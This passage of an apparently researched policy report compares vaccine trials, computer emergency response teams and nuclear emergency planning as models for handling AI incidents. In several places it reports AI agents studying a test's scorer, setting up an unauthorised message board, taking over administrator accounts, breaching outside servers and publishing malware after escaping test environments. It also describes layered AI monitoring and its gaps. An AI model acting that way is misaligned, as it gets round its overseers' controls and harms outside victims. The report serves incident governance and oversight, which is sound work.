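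Regulators would therefore have to accept different evidence. Researchers could measure a correlate of protection instead of waiting for volunteers to fall ill. A correlate is an immune response, such as a certain level of antibodies, that reliably predicts whether someone is protected. Researchers would need to have established it beforehand, and it might not hold for a new virus. A single-dose vaccine would also save several weeks.

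A trial that measures illness may also fail to reach an answer if the outbreak shrinks and there are too few cases. In the Tumaini trial, researchers vaccinate people exposed to confirmed patients to see whether Ervebo reduces severe illness and death. A WHO official expected results to take several months, according to Yeni Safak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*.

After a trial succeeds, distribution takes more time. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine needed freezers at −60 °C or colder for long-term storage, which many clinics did not have. Supply and price can also be obstacles. Doctors Without Borders called for enough affordable doses of any Bundibugyo vaccine, according to WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026). People may also refuse a vaccine, and a fast programme can make them more suspicious of it.

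Vaccine developers have one advantage over people who defend computers, because viruses cannot study the defences against them. Some variants partly escape a vaccine, but they arise through chance mutations. A human attacker can read a software patch, work out which flaw it fixes and attack anyone who has not installed it. AI agents can also study their obstacles, as OpenAI's did in July when they investigated how their test's scorer worked. A defence prepared in advance may lose much of its value if attackers can practise against it, which is one argument for giving defenders early access to new AI models.

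## Computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team collects reports of attacks and software flaws, verifies them, and warns the people who can make repairs. Attackers can also read these warnings, so the teams have had to work out whom to tell first and how long to keep a flaw secret from everyone else.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began spreading across the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote this one. According to *The Morris Worm*, it hit an estimated 6,000 computers within 24 hours, about a tenth of all those then online. The affected computers ran an operating system called Berkeley Unix, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm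 is?* (2024).

Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to reach everyone else. Some administrators had unplugged their machines for safety and so missed the emailed repair instructions.

William Scherlis of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal (2015), DARPA's deputy director for research and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute agreed on 14 November to set up a team in Pittsburgh. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December, 34 days after the worm. It is now the CERT Coordination Center. Many countries have since set up national teams, and in the United States, CISA does much of this work.

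### Trust in place of authority

Suppose a water company tells a computer emergency response team that a stranger has logged in to one of its pump controllers. The team first asks for logs, to rule out an engineer working from home. If the intrusion is real, the team tells other water companies which network address to block, without naming the victim. If the intruder used a flaw in the controller, the team also contacts the manufacturer and any other firm whose products contain the flawed component, so that they can release their fixes at the same time.

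Most computer emergency response teams cannot order anyone to act. The first one was part of a university institute, and the machines it wanted to protect had thousands of owners, some of them abroad. Legal powers might also have reduced the number of reports, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to say little. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US investigation, relied on voluntary help from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. The board's leaders believed companies had come to understand that it was not a regulator and was not looking for someone to blame.

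Teams have developed customs that make it safer to share confidential information. They mark each document with a colour that shows who may see it, from red (only the named recipients) to clear (anyone). No court enforces the colours, but a team that ignored them would soon stop receiving documents. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, admits new teams only if existing members vouch for them.

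Cooperation based on trust works well among people who already know one another. It helps less with a small company that has never dealt with a response team, because nobody can build years of trust during an emergency. Even a trusted team cannot make a careless owner install a fix. CISA can issue emergency directives that civilian federal agencies must follow, but it has no such authority over most of the private companies that run power stations and hospitals.

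### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The teams' most developed procedure deals with flaws that attackers have not yet found. It normally has four steps:

1. **Private report.** The person who finds the flaw tells the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it. If the maker does not answer, the finder can ask a response team to step in.
2. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet while the maker works on a repair. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days even if there is no patch, so a maker cannot delay for ever.
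3. **Patch.** The maker writes and tests the repair.
4. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch together with a description of the flaw. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.

Once a flaw is published, defenders race to protect their systems before attackers exploit it. An embargo gives defenders a head start, but one careless person who knows about the flaw can end the embargo early. Suppose that each organisation that knows about the flaw has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that *n* organisations keep it secret for *d* days is then 0.999 raised to the power *nd*. Five organisations would have about an 80 per cent chance of keeping the secret for 45 days, but 500 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping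 it for ten days. An embargo therefore works best for a product with one maker, and worst for a component that thousands of other products contain.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free software component that records what happens on a computer system. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation write and maintain it. In 2013 they accepted a new feature that made it easier to store and retrieve data. The feature contained a serious flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell. If an attacker could get a certain line of text into the records, for instance by typing it into a form, Log4j might fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it.

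| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud emails Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration |
| 29 November | Apache begins reviewing repairs on a public website |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds a repair to its public code and marks a trial version, without issuing a warning |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly obscured demonstration on WeChat; reports of attacks follow |
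| 10 December | Apache releases the patch earlier than planned and publishes the CVE number; CISA issues a statement |
| 14–28 December | Apache publishes four more flaws and three further upgrades |
| 17 December | CISA gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw |

Apache never attempted a full embargo, because it thought one would be impractical for such widely used software. The repair may have revealed the flaw. BoundaryX's post analysed Apache's trial version, so the Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had found the flaw there, although it could not confirm this. The board found signs of exploitation from 1 December, but they matched the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. It found no evidence that hostile groups had used the flaw before 9 December.

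One company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of publication, and by the fifth day the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Security researchers were scanning as well as attackers, which made it harder for defenders to identify the attackers.

The defenders' network of trust sped up information sharing. Members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the group through which CISA works with companies, gave the agency 17 analyses days before it would otherwise have seen them. CISA also opened chat channels where members could exchange information in real time. But many people first heard of the flaw on Twitter, and responders had trouble finding an authoritative source of advice.

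Finding every copy of Log4j took defenders longer than writing the patch. There was no list of its users because anyone could download it and build it into another product. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly what sixteen full-time employees work in a year. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, which an emergency team could not have worked out for them in a few days. The US Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

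Attacks were fewer than many experts had feared, and the board knew of no significant ones on critical infrastructure. This is only mildly reassuring because nobody had reliable figures. Many organisations did not record whether attackers had exploited the flaw, and reporting was mostly voluntary.

The board was also worried about China's rules requiring companies to tell the government about flaws. Press reports suggested that Chinese officials had punished Alibaba over its handling of this flaw. China told the board that Alibaba had notified the ministry responsible on 13 December, nineteen days after the engineer wrote to Apache, but did not answer the board's question about punishment. The board feared that such rules could give a government early access to unpatched flaws and discourage researchers from reporting them to software makers. Any government that made companies report unpatched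 flaws to it would have to show that it would not use them for its own attacks.

### The American system in 2026

Companies take a legal risk when they share information about attacks, for example if it contains customers' data. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, but Congress has let it lapse twice, during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress then extended the law to 30 September, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports that the next extension, which the House has approved, runs only to 11 December.

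Few legislators object to the sharing itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, insisted that any long-term renewal include a free speech provision. The House put a renewal to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version stalled in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and funding, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Company lawyers have to assume that the law's protection could lapse at the next deadline, so they may advise sharing less even while it is in force.

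There was a similar scare over the CVE catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs under contract to the US government. In April 2025 MITRE revealed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place, and for about a day it seemed that the catalogue might shut down. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the expiring contract was worth $57.8 million and that CISA had extended it by eleven months.

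CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove that deadline. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, cites unnamed sources who said that the catalogue had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* that a legislator planned to write CISA's role into law. The workload is now the more immediate problem. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, reports that the catalogue had gained more than 67,000 records in 2026 by late September, partly because AI tools are finding more flaws. CISA responded with a plan to improve the quality of the records but set no targets.

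Mandatory reporting has taken the longest. A 2022 law required CISA to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents. The rule proposed in April 2024 would give a company 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The law also lets CISA subpoena companies that it believes have failed to report, a power that response teams have traditionally lacked.

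CISA missed target dates for its final CIRCIA incident reporting rule in October 2025 and May 2026, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), and missed a third in September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule was still under review on 10 November, when CISA expanded its existing incident report form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

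A deadline that starts at discovery, like the rule's, would probably not have sped up the response to the July attack by OpenAI's agents. CISA would still have had to work out whose agents they were.

### Extending the system to AI

CISA was preparing for AI incidents by June 2024, when its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran a simulated attack with more than 50 specialists. SecurityWeek reported that the participants looked for weaknesses in their response procedures and for information that companies, government agencies and foreign partners could usefully share. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the lessons from this exercise and a second one were to go into a playbook.

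The exercises helped people meet and learn whom to call, which is valuable in a system that depends on trust. But the participants knew they were dealing with an AI incident, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had no hint of that when they saw the agents' message board.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) asks members to share information "early and often" because AI systems are complex and the cause of a security problem can be hard to find. The playbook imposes no requirements, so a company that wants to keep an incident quiet can ignore it.

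The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create a permanent information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have such centres, through which members exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the AI centre would be the first without a specific sector. This makes sense because a hospital and a bank may use the same model and so have the same weakness. But members with so little else in common could find it harder to trust each other, especially if they include rival AI developers.

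The plan gave no date or budget for the centre. Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at CISA could make it harder for the agency to take on the project. CISA would have to find experienced people, because members will not share sensitive details with a centre that cannot use them.

Under a 2026 executive order, the government has since built something narrower, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that handles software flaws discovered by AI models. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (formerly Defense) manage it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how it checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to software makers through a platform run by the Software Engineering Institute, the home of the original 1988 team. This speeds up ordinary disclosure as AI produces far more reports. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle depends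 on the 2015 sharing law, so another lapse could hurt it too. Some researchers want developers to use a similar channel to report dangerous capabilities in the models themselves.

### Agents with valid credentials

Response teams built these arrangements around intruders, people who enter a system they have no right to use. A company that uses an AI agent usually gives it the access it needs to do its work, including an account, passwords and permission to change files. If the agent then deletes a customer database, no intrusion has occurred, because the company gave it access.

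Teams warn one another by exchanging the addresses of attackers' servers and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. An agent that works from its operator's own machines with its operator's own tools may leave neither, which makes it harder to notice. Investigators then have to look for odd behaviour, which takes longer to interpret. OpenAI's alert of 19 July, for example, was about unusual use of internal accounts.

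Security specialists have dealt with the misuse of valid credentials for decades, because thieves steal passwords and employees sometimes turn against their employers. Many of their methods also work for AI agents, such as keeping detailed logs and giving each user as little access as possible. When a thief uses a stolen password, its owner can confirm that someone else logged in, and responders can treat everything the thief did as hostile. An agent, however, may be the rightful user, and most of its actions may have been what its operator wanted. Responders then have to compare each action with the agent's instructions, which may be vague. Canceling the agent's access also stops its legitimate work.

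The law is also unclear. According to National Law Review, the federal reporting rule will cover an incident only if it jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". The attack on Hugging Face would easily meet this condition, because OpenAI had no right to use its servers. The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster is less clear. A company that wanted to avoid reporting such an incident could argue that it had authorised the agents to use its computers. A lawyer could also argue that permission to take a test does not include permission to seize administrator accounts.

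Disclosure also works badly when no patch reliably fixes the problem. Installing the right version of Log4j protected users from the original flaw. By contrast, a developer that finds its model prone to breaking out of test environments can retrain it or add monitoring, but may not be able to show that the tendency has gone, and cannot update copies that others have already downloaded. It would therefore have no obvious date to end an embargo. If it published instructions for provoking the behaviour, attackers could use them immediately, but if it kept them secret, other developers might repeat the mistake.

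Response teams are much better suited to matching a victim's evidence with the company whose agents caused the damage, a job that nobody had in July. A team could do this without legal powers if the frontier developers answered its questions, and there are few enough developers to keep a secret for some time. The developers would have to keep logs that link each outside connection to a particular agent, and trust the team with evidence that might later help a prosecutor.

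## Nuclear emergency planning

People who plan for nuclear accidents may never see one, so they learn mainly from exercises, whereas computer emergency teams get plenty of practice from real attacks. If a nuclear plant had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, an official who managed its emergency plan for 20 years would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of needing it. The same official would practise the plan ten times if the plant held a full exercise every two years, as American plants usually do.

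### Planning zones

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactive material escaped, but for days officials disagreed about whether people nearby should leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, issued stricter planning rules seventeen months later in *Emergency Planning* (1980). Under the current version, eCFR's *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, the NRC normally cannot issue an operating licence for a new power reactor until it finds "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency.

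Each large plant has two planning zones. Within about 10 miles, people could breathe in radioactive material or receive a dose as it passes overhead, so the plan covers evacuation, staying indoors and potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid. Within about 50 miles the main concern is contaminated food and water.

Zones also help officials avoid moving people unnecessarily. A typical NRC map has circles at 2, 5 and 10 miles, divided into wedges. If there were sixteen equal wedges, and officials evacuated everyone within 2 miles plus the three downwind wedges out to 5 miles, they would clear about 25 square miles instead of the full 10-mile zone's 314. If the release is larger than expected, state officials can extend protective actions beyond the zones, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, an industry guide.

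The off-site standards do not apply to a small reactor whose emergency zone covers only the plant's own grounds instead of the usual 10 miles. If a state or county refuses to take part in planning, the operator can submit its own plan, and the NRC may presume that local officials would generally follow it in an emergency. This seems optimistic, because those officials would never have practised the plan.

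### From a reading to a response

The operator must sort emergencies into four classes, using criteria that include the state of the plant's systems and the radioactivity it releases. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines each class.

| Class | Situation | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | The plant's safety could decline, or there may be a security threat | Staff take the first steps of the plan and get ready for more |
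| Alert | Safety has declined substantially or could do so | Emergency staff stand ready, and outside authorities receive reports on the plant |
| Site area emergency | Major failures of equipment that protects the public have happened or are likely | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or is imminent, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Protective actions for the public begin, as planned in advance |

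Suppose engineers at a nuclear plant have calculated that a reading of 1,000 units on the exhaust monitor would mean a dangerous dose for people beyond the fence. They take "dangerous" from the Environmental Protection Agency's guides, which set the expected dose at which officials should protect the public. The plant's emergency plan therefore lists a reading of 1,000 units or more as a general emergency. If the monitor showed 1,200 one night, the reading would exceed that threshold.

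The shift supervisor does not need to know which pipe has failed to declare a general emergency. Under long-standing NRC deadlines, the supervisor has 15 minutes to declare the emergency class and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The authorities' plans rely on the operator's information for the minimum first response, so they can start before taking their own measurements. They alert the public, while the operator and outside teams monitor doses continuously. Officials still have to decide who should leave and who should stay indoors, because that depends on the wind, the roads and the people concerned.

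A supervisor can also declare a general emergency before any radioactive material escapes if the core is about to suffer substantial damage. Reactors have automatic shutdown systems, which some proposals for AI take as a model.

An incident at OpenAI in June 2026 shows the advantage of fixed classes. On-call staff recognised an unauthorised message board and then had to judge for themselves whether it mattered. A nuclear plan settles that question months before an incident. However, engineers must have anticipated the right instrument reading, and the public depends on an operator who may be reluctant to declare an emergency.

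### Graded exercises

Operators, states and counties rehearse their emergency plans together. FEMA officials watch the state and local teams, NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, and the teams must correct any deficiencies an exercise exposes. The NRC relies on FEMA's opinion of the off-site plans when deciding whether to license a plant, and it can order a working plant to shut down if serious faults persist. A poor result can therefore cost the operator a great deal of money, which was not true of CISA's voluntary AI exercises.

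FEMA bases its licensing finding mainly on the written plans, so exercises are better evidence that people can carry those plans out. But exercises are easier than a real emergency because participants usually know the date, roads are open, and nobody is worrying about their own family. An exercise also tests whether teams follow the plan, so a team could earn a good grade for carrying out a harmful plan.

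### How Sweden discovered Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the gate of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 km away, detected radioactive material on employees. The plant declared an alert and sent away nonessential personnel, although its own reactor buildings and exhaust stacks showed nothing unusual.

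The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Swedish experts traced the source of the radiation detected at Forsmark. The institute learned of the readings at around 10 a.m. and assembled its emergency group at 10:30. Soon afterwards, a research centre 200 km down the coast and authorities in Finland and Denmark also reported abnormal radiation. At 12:15 the National Defence Research Institute learned of the suspected leak at Forsmark and analysed an air sample from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive substances in the sample showed that they came from a reactor accident. Wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, which ruled out every Swedish plant and left a list of possible sites that included Chernobyl. The analysts reported this at around 13:00.

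Sweden informed its scientific attaché in Moscow and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Soviet Union confirmed the explosions at Chernobyl that evening. *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* gives the account of the Swedish geological survey (SGU).

Most of Sweden's emergency planning was for accidents at its own plants and covered only 5 of its 24 counties. The cloud was traced with an air-sampling network that the defence institute had built to detect nuclear weapons tests. Sweden could have noticed sooner, because radiation had begun to rise at some of its 25 permanent monitoring stations on 27 April, but the institute started collecting their data systematically only the next day. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when its security tools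 produced signals that nobody was connecting.

### The two conventions of 1986

Governments adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The first, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". It must then promptly share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and update this information as the emergency develops. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times.

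"Forthwith" sets no measurable deadline, although it sounds stricter than the 24 hours in the International Health Regulations. The government also judges for itself whether a release could matter abroad. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country may opt out of both when it joins.

The physics of radiation makes up for some of this, because a large release of radioactive material is almost certain to be discovered. In the earlier calculation about hiding an outbreak, a government gained by reporting if others were likely enough to discover the truth. A government can still delay discovery of a release by a day or two, which may be when people living near the plant most need a warning.

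The second treaty covers assistance in a nuclear accident. IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* explains that countries tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could offer, but each decides whether to answer a request and on what terms. A country that needs help can therefore quickly find out whom to ask, but it is not guaranteed to receive any. The treaty had 131 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

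### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

The United States has its own reserve of specialists, the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). President Ford set it up in 1974 after a rise in nuclear extortion cases, according to an NNSA brochure. NEST now combines more than 20 units. Some search for hidden nuclear material, while others deal with damaged weapons, use aircraft to measure radiation or advise doctors on radiation injuries.

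Many members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) are volunteers or hold another government post. One is a physical scientist at the Los Alamos field office who is on call for radiological accidents (NNSA, 2024). A report carried by WGCU (2024), a Florida public broadcaster, likened NEST to a volunteer fire department with high-level security clearances. This arrangement suits rare emergencies because scientists who handle nuclear material every week stay in practice and cost little extra, while a full-time team would wait years for work and might lose its skills.

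This works only if employers release people and keep them trained. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order approved in August, therefore makes each participating laboratory and plant responsible for finding, training and maintaining its own responders and their equipment. It also puts one director in charge. The order sensibly lets the director depart from the department's rules when lives, vital infrastructure or national interests require an immediate decision, but keeps the director accountable by requiring a written explanation within 24 hours.

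NEST also practices at large public events. In the summer of 2026 it sent people to World Cup venues in 11 American cities while continuing its other duties, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). That account is promotional and gives no response times, so it is weak evidence of how NEST would manage two real emergencies at once. If there are too few people, the order puts missions that protect the United States ahead of help for other countries.

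### The evacuation after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, and it later extended the evacuation to heavily contaminated areas to the north-west. More than 150,000 people had to move, according to *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency*. More than 50 hospital patients died during the evacuation or soon afterwards, from causes such as kidney failure and hypothermia, because the move interrupted their care.

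Many more died later. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), Japan's official count of indirect deaths from the disaster, gives 2,350 for Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2025, including 2,112 people older than 65. The count covers deaths from worsened injuries and from the physical strain of living as an evacuee. It includes people who fled the tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths. Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) also reports problems with how officials certify them.

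A comparison with neighbouring Miyagi suggests that the nuclear accident accounts for many of Fukushima's indirect deaths. The tsunami killed far more people in Miyagi, yet Miyagi recorded only 932 indirect deaths, 97 per cent of them within a year. In Fukushima, 40 per cent occurred later than that. Long displacement seems to have caused many of these deaths, so a better-organised first week would have prevented only some of them.

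The first move was still dangerous for frail people. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) studied five nursing homes in Minamisoma. The homes were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, in an area where the government had told people to stay indoors, but all five evacuated because they feared radiation or were running out of supplies. Residents then died at 2.68 times the earlier rate. Three homes moved people about 300 km without government help, to places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on thin mattresses and had no medical supplies for three days. A fourth moved its residents once, with government support and its own medical service, and their death rate did not rise. It was a rehabilitation home, so its residents may already have been stronger.

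Written plans had not prevented this. In 2006, 54 of the prefecture's 59 municipalities had reported having evacuation strategies, but Nomura and colleagues found that preparation varied widely between homes and that some homes never coordinated with the prefecture.

The earlier study had no comparison group of homes that had not evacuated. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, added such homes from a nearby city. They then estimated how much life expectancy 191 residents and 184 staff of three Minamisoma homes would lose in different circumstances.

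| Scenario | Source of harm | Days of life lost, all people together |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid evacuation in March, as happened | Evacuation (residents only) | 11,000 |
| Prepared evacuation in June | Radiation | 27 |
| No evacuation, 20 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 1,100 |
| No evacuation, 100 mSv in the first year | Radiation | 5,800 |

Japan used 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year as its threshold for later evacuations. The rapid evacuation shortened residents' lives by an average of 58 days. The total loss was ten times what it would have been if everyone had stayed and received that dose. If the figures in the table continue in roughly a straight line, a rushed evacuation would have done less harm than staying only if the dose had approached 200 mSv. The result depends heavily on age. Radiation can take decades to cause cancer, so young staff had more to gain from leaving than residents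 in their eighties.

The figure for June is probably too favourable, since it assumes that good preparation would have made the move itself harmless. Staying also required food, fuel and medicine, which were running short, and in March nobody knew how much more radioactive material would escape. Even so, officials could have known beforehand that moving frail people is dangerous. An emergency plan needs supplies and staff to shelter them where they are, and beds at the destination if they have to be moved.

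### Why the model works for nuclear plants

American nuclear power reactors are located at just over fifty sites, so planners can map each site and name the official to call in an emergency. There are also few frontier AI developers, but millions of customers use their models, and people can run downloadable models almost anywhere.

Nuclear plant operators need a licence, and officials can stop a new plant from opening if they find its emergency plan inadequate. This gives the owner a strong reason to pay for exercises. One proposed reporting regime for AI incidents cites nuclear rules, but a regulator with no licence to refuse would need some other penalty.

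Most important, outsiders can measure radiation, and scientists have studied its effects on atomic bomb survivors for decades. An engineer can therefore convert a reading into a dose, and a dose into an approximate risk. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate when an AI agent opens an unexpected network connection. Gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl, but nobody outside OpenAI could have detected its agents' message board in June.

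## Monitoring and reporting AI incidents

Most traces of an AI incident are in one company's computer logs, so outsiders usually learn of the incident only if the company tells them or the damage affects them.

### Who can see an incident

Developers have the most visibility into AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the usual monitoring arrangement as having several layers. Fast filters screen model inputs and outputs, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and others periodically search stored logs for problems the filters missed. These layers still leave gaps. The paper cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

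Logs are also of little use until somebody reads them. Anthropic kept records of its cyber evaluations but began searching them for escapes only on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search missed some test runs with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

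Victims may notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but they often don't. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations its models had breached, and the two it reached had detected nothing. In the same episode, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. PyPI probably had no way of telling that the malware came from a misconfigured AI test.

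Outside testers can examine a model closely before its release. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident during its own testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But testers see only the situations they set up, and they can miss the same problems as the developer. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's test environments, knew that the environments were connected to the internet.

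Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, much like event-based disease surveillance. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025. The OECD's monitor scans reputable media, and the AIAAIC Repository accepts submissions from the public. These databases can reveal a pattern of harm across many companies' products, but they miss minor events and anything that no journalist hears about. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so readers can't safely compare the two totals.

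### Why incident counts do not measure risk

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a database may show more incidents than a year earlier. The systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them more, or a larger share of incidents may be reaching the database. If people use a system for *N* hours, it causes *r* incidents per hour, and the database records a share *q* of them, the database will contain about *Nrq* incidents.

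Suppose a database records 20 incidents in one year and 60 in the next. All four explanations in this invented example fit.

| Case | Hours of use | Incidents per million hours | Share recorded | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, if use grew | 30 million | 20 | 10% | 60 |
| Second year, if danger grew | 10 million | 60 | 10% | 60 |
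| Second year, if reporting improved | 10 million | 20 | 30% | 60 |
| Second year, if use grew and danger fell | 60 million | 10 | 10% | 60 |

A government would want to restrict the system if the danger had tripled and probably leave it alone if the danger had halved, but it cannot tell from the count which has happened.

Developers know how much people use their models, but they still have to choose a sensible measure of use to calculate an incident rate. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in all, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second, though the models' behaviour was the same. Neither rate applies to customers, because the models in these tests ran without the usual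 safeguards against hacking.

### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

Health agencies could not count COVID-19 cases accurately in real time, so they judged what stage the epidemic had reached and chose measures to suit. Abraham and colleagues propose doing the same for each type of AI incident, with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
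2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are few and mild because the controls work.

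A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide spending, so an agency might only monitor a rare problem but send investigators when a problem is growing.

Analysts work out the phase by first correcting the records for late reporting, then dividing by the amount of use, adjusting for media attention and looking for lasting changes in the rate. Abraham and colleagues tried this on self-driving cars because California offers an unusually good way to check the results. Companies that test such cars there must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties.

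The news-based record tracked the official record poorly. It contained 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57 per cent of the months. From 2019 on, it never showed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the official record showed as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

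The phases agreed no better, with the two records giving the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers count 85 months in a period that, by their own dates, lasted 74. The comparison shows that news reports are a poor guide to the number of collisions, but they may be a better guide to the serious ones, because the official record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover.

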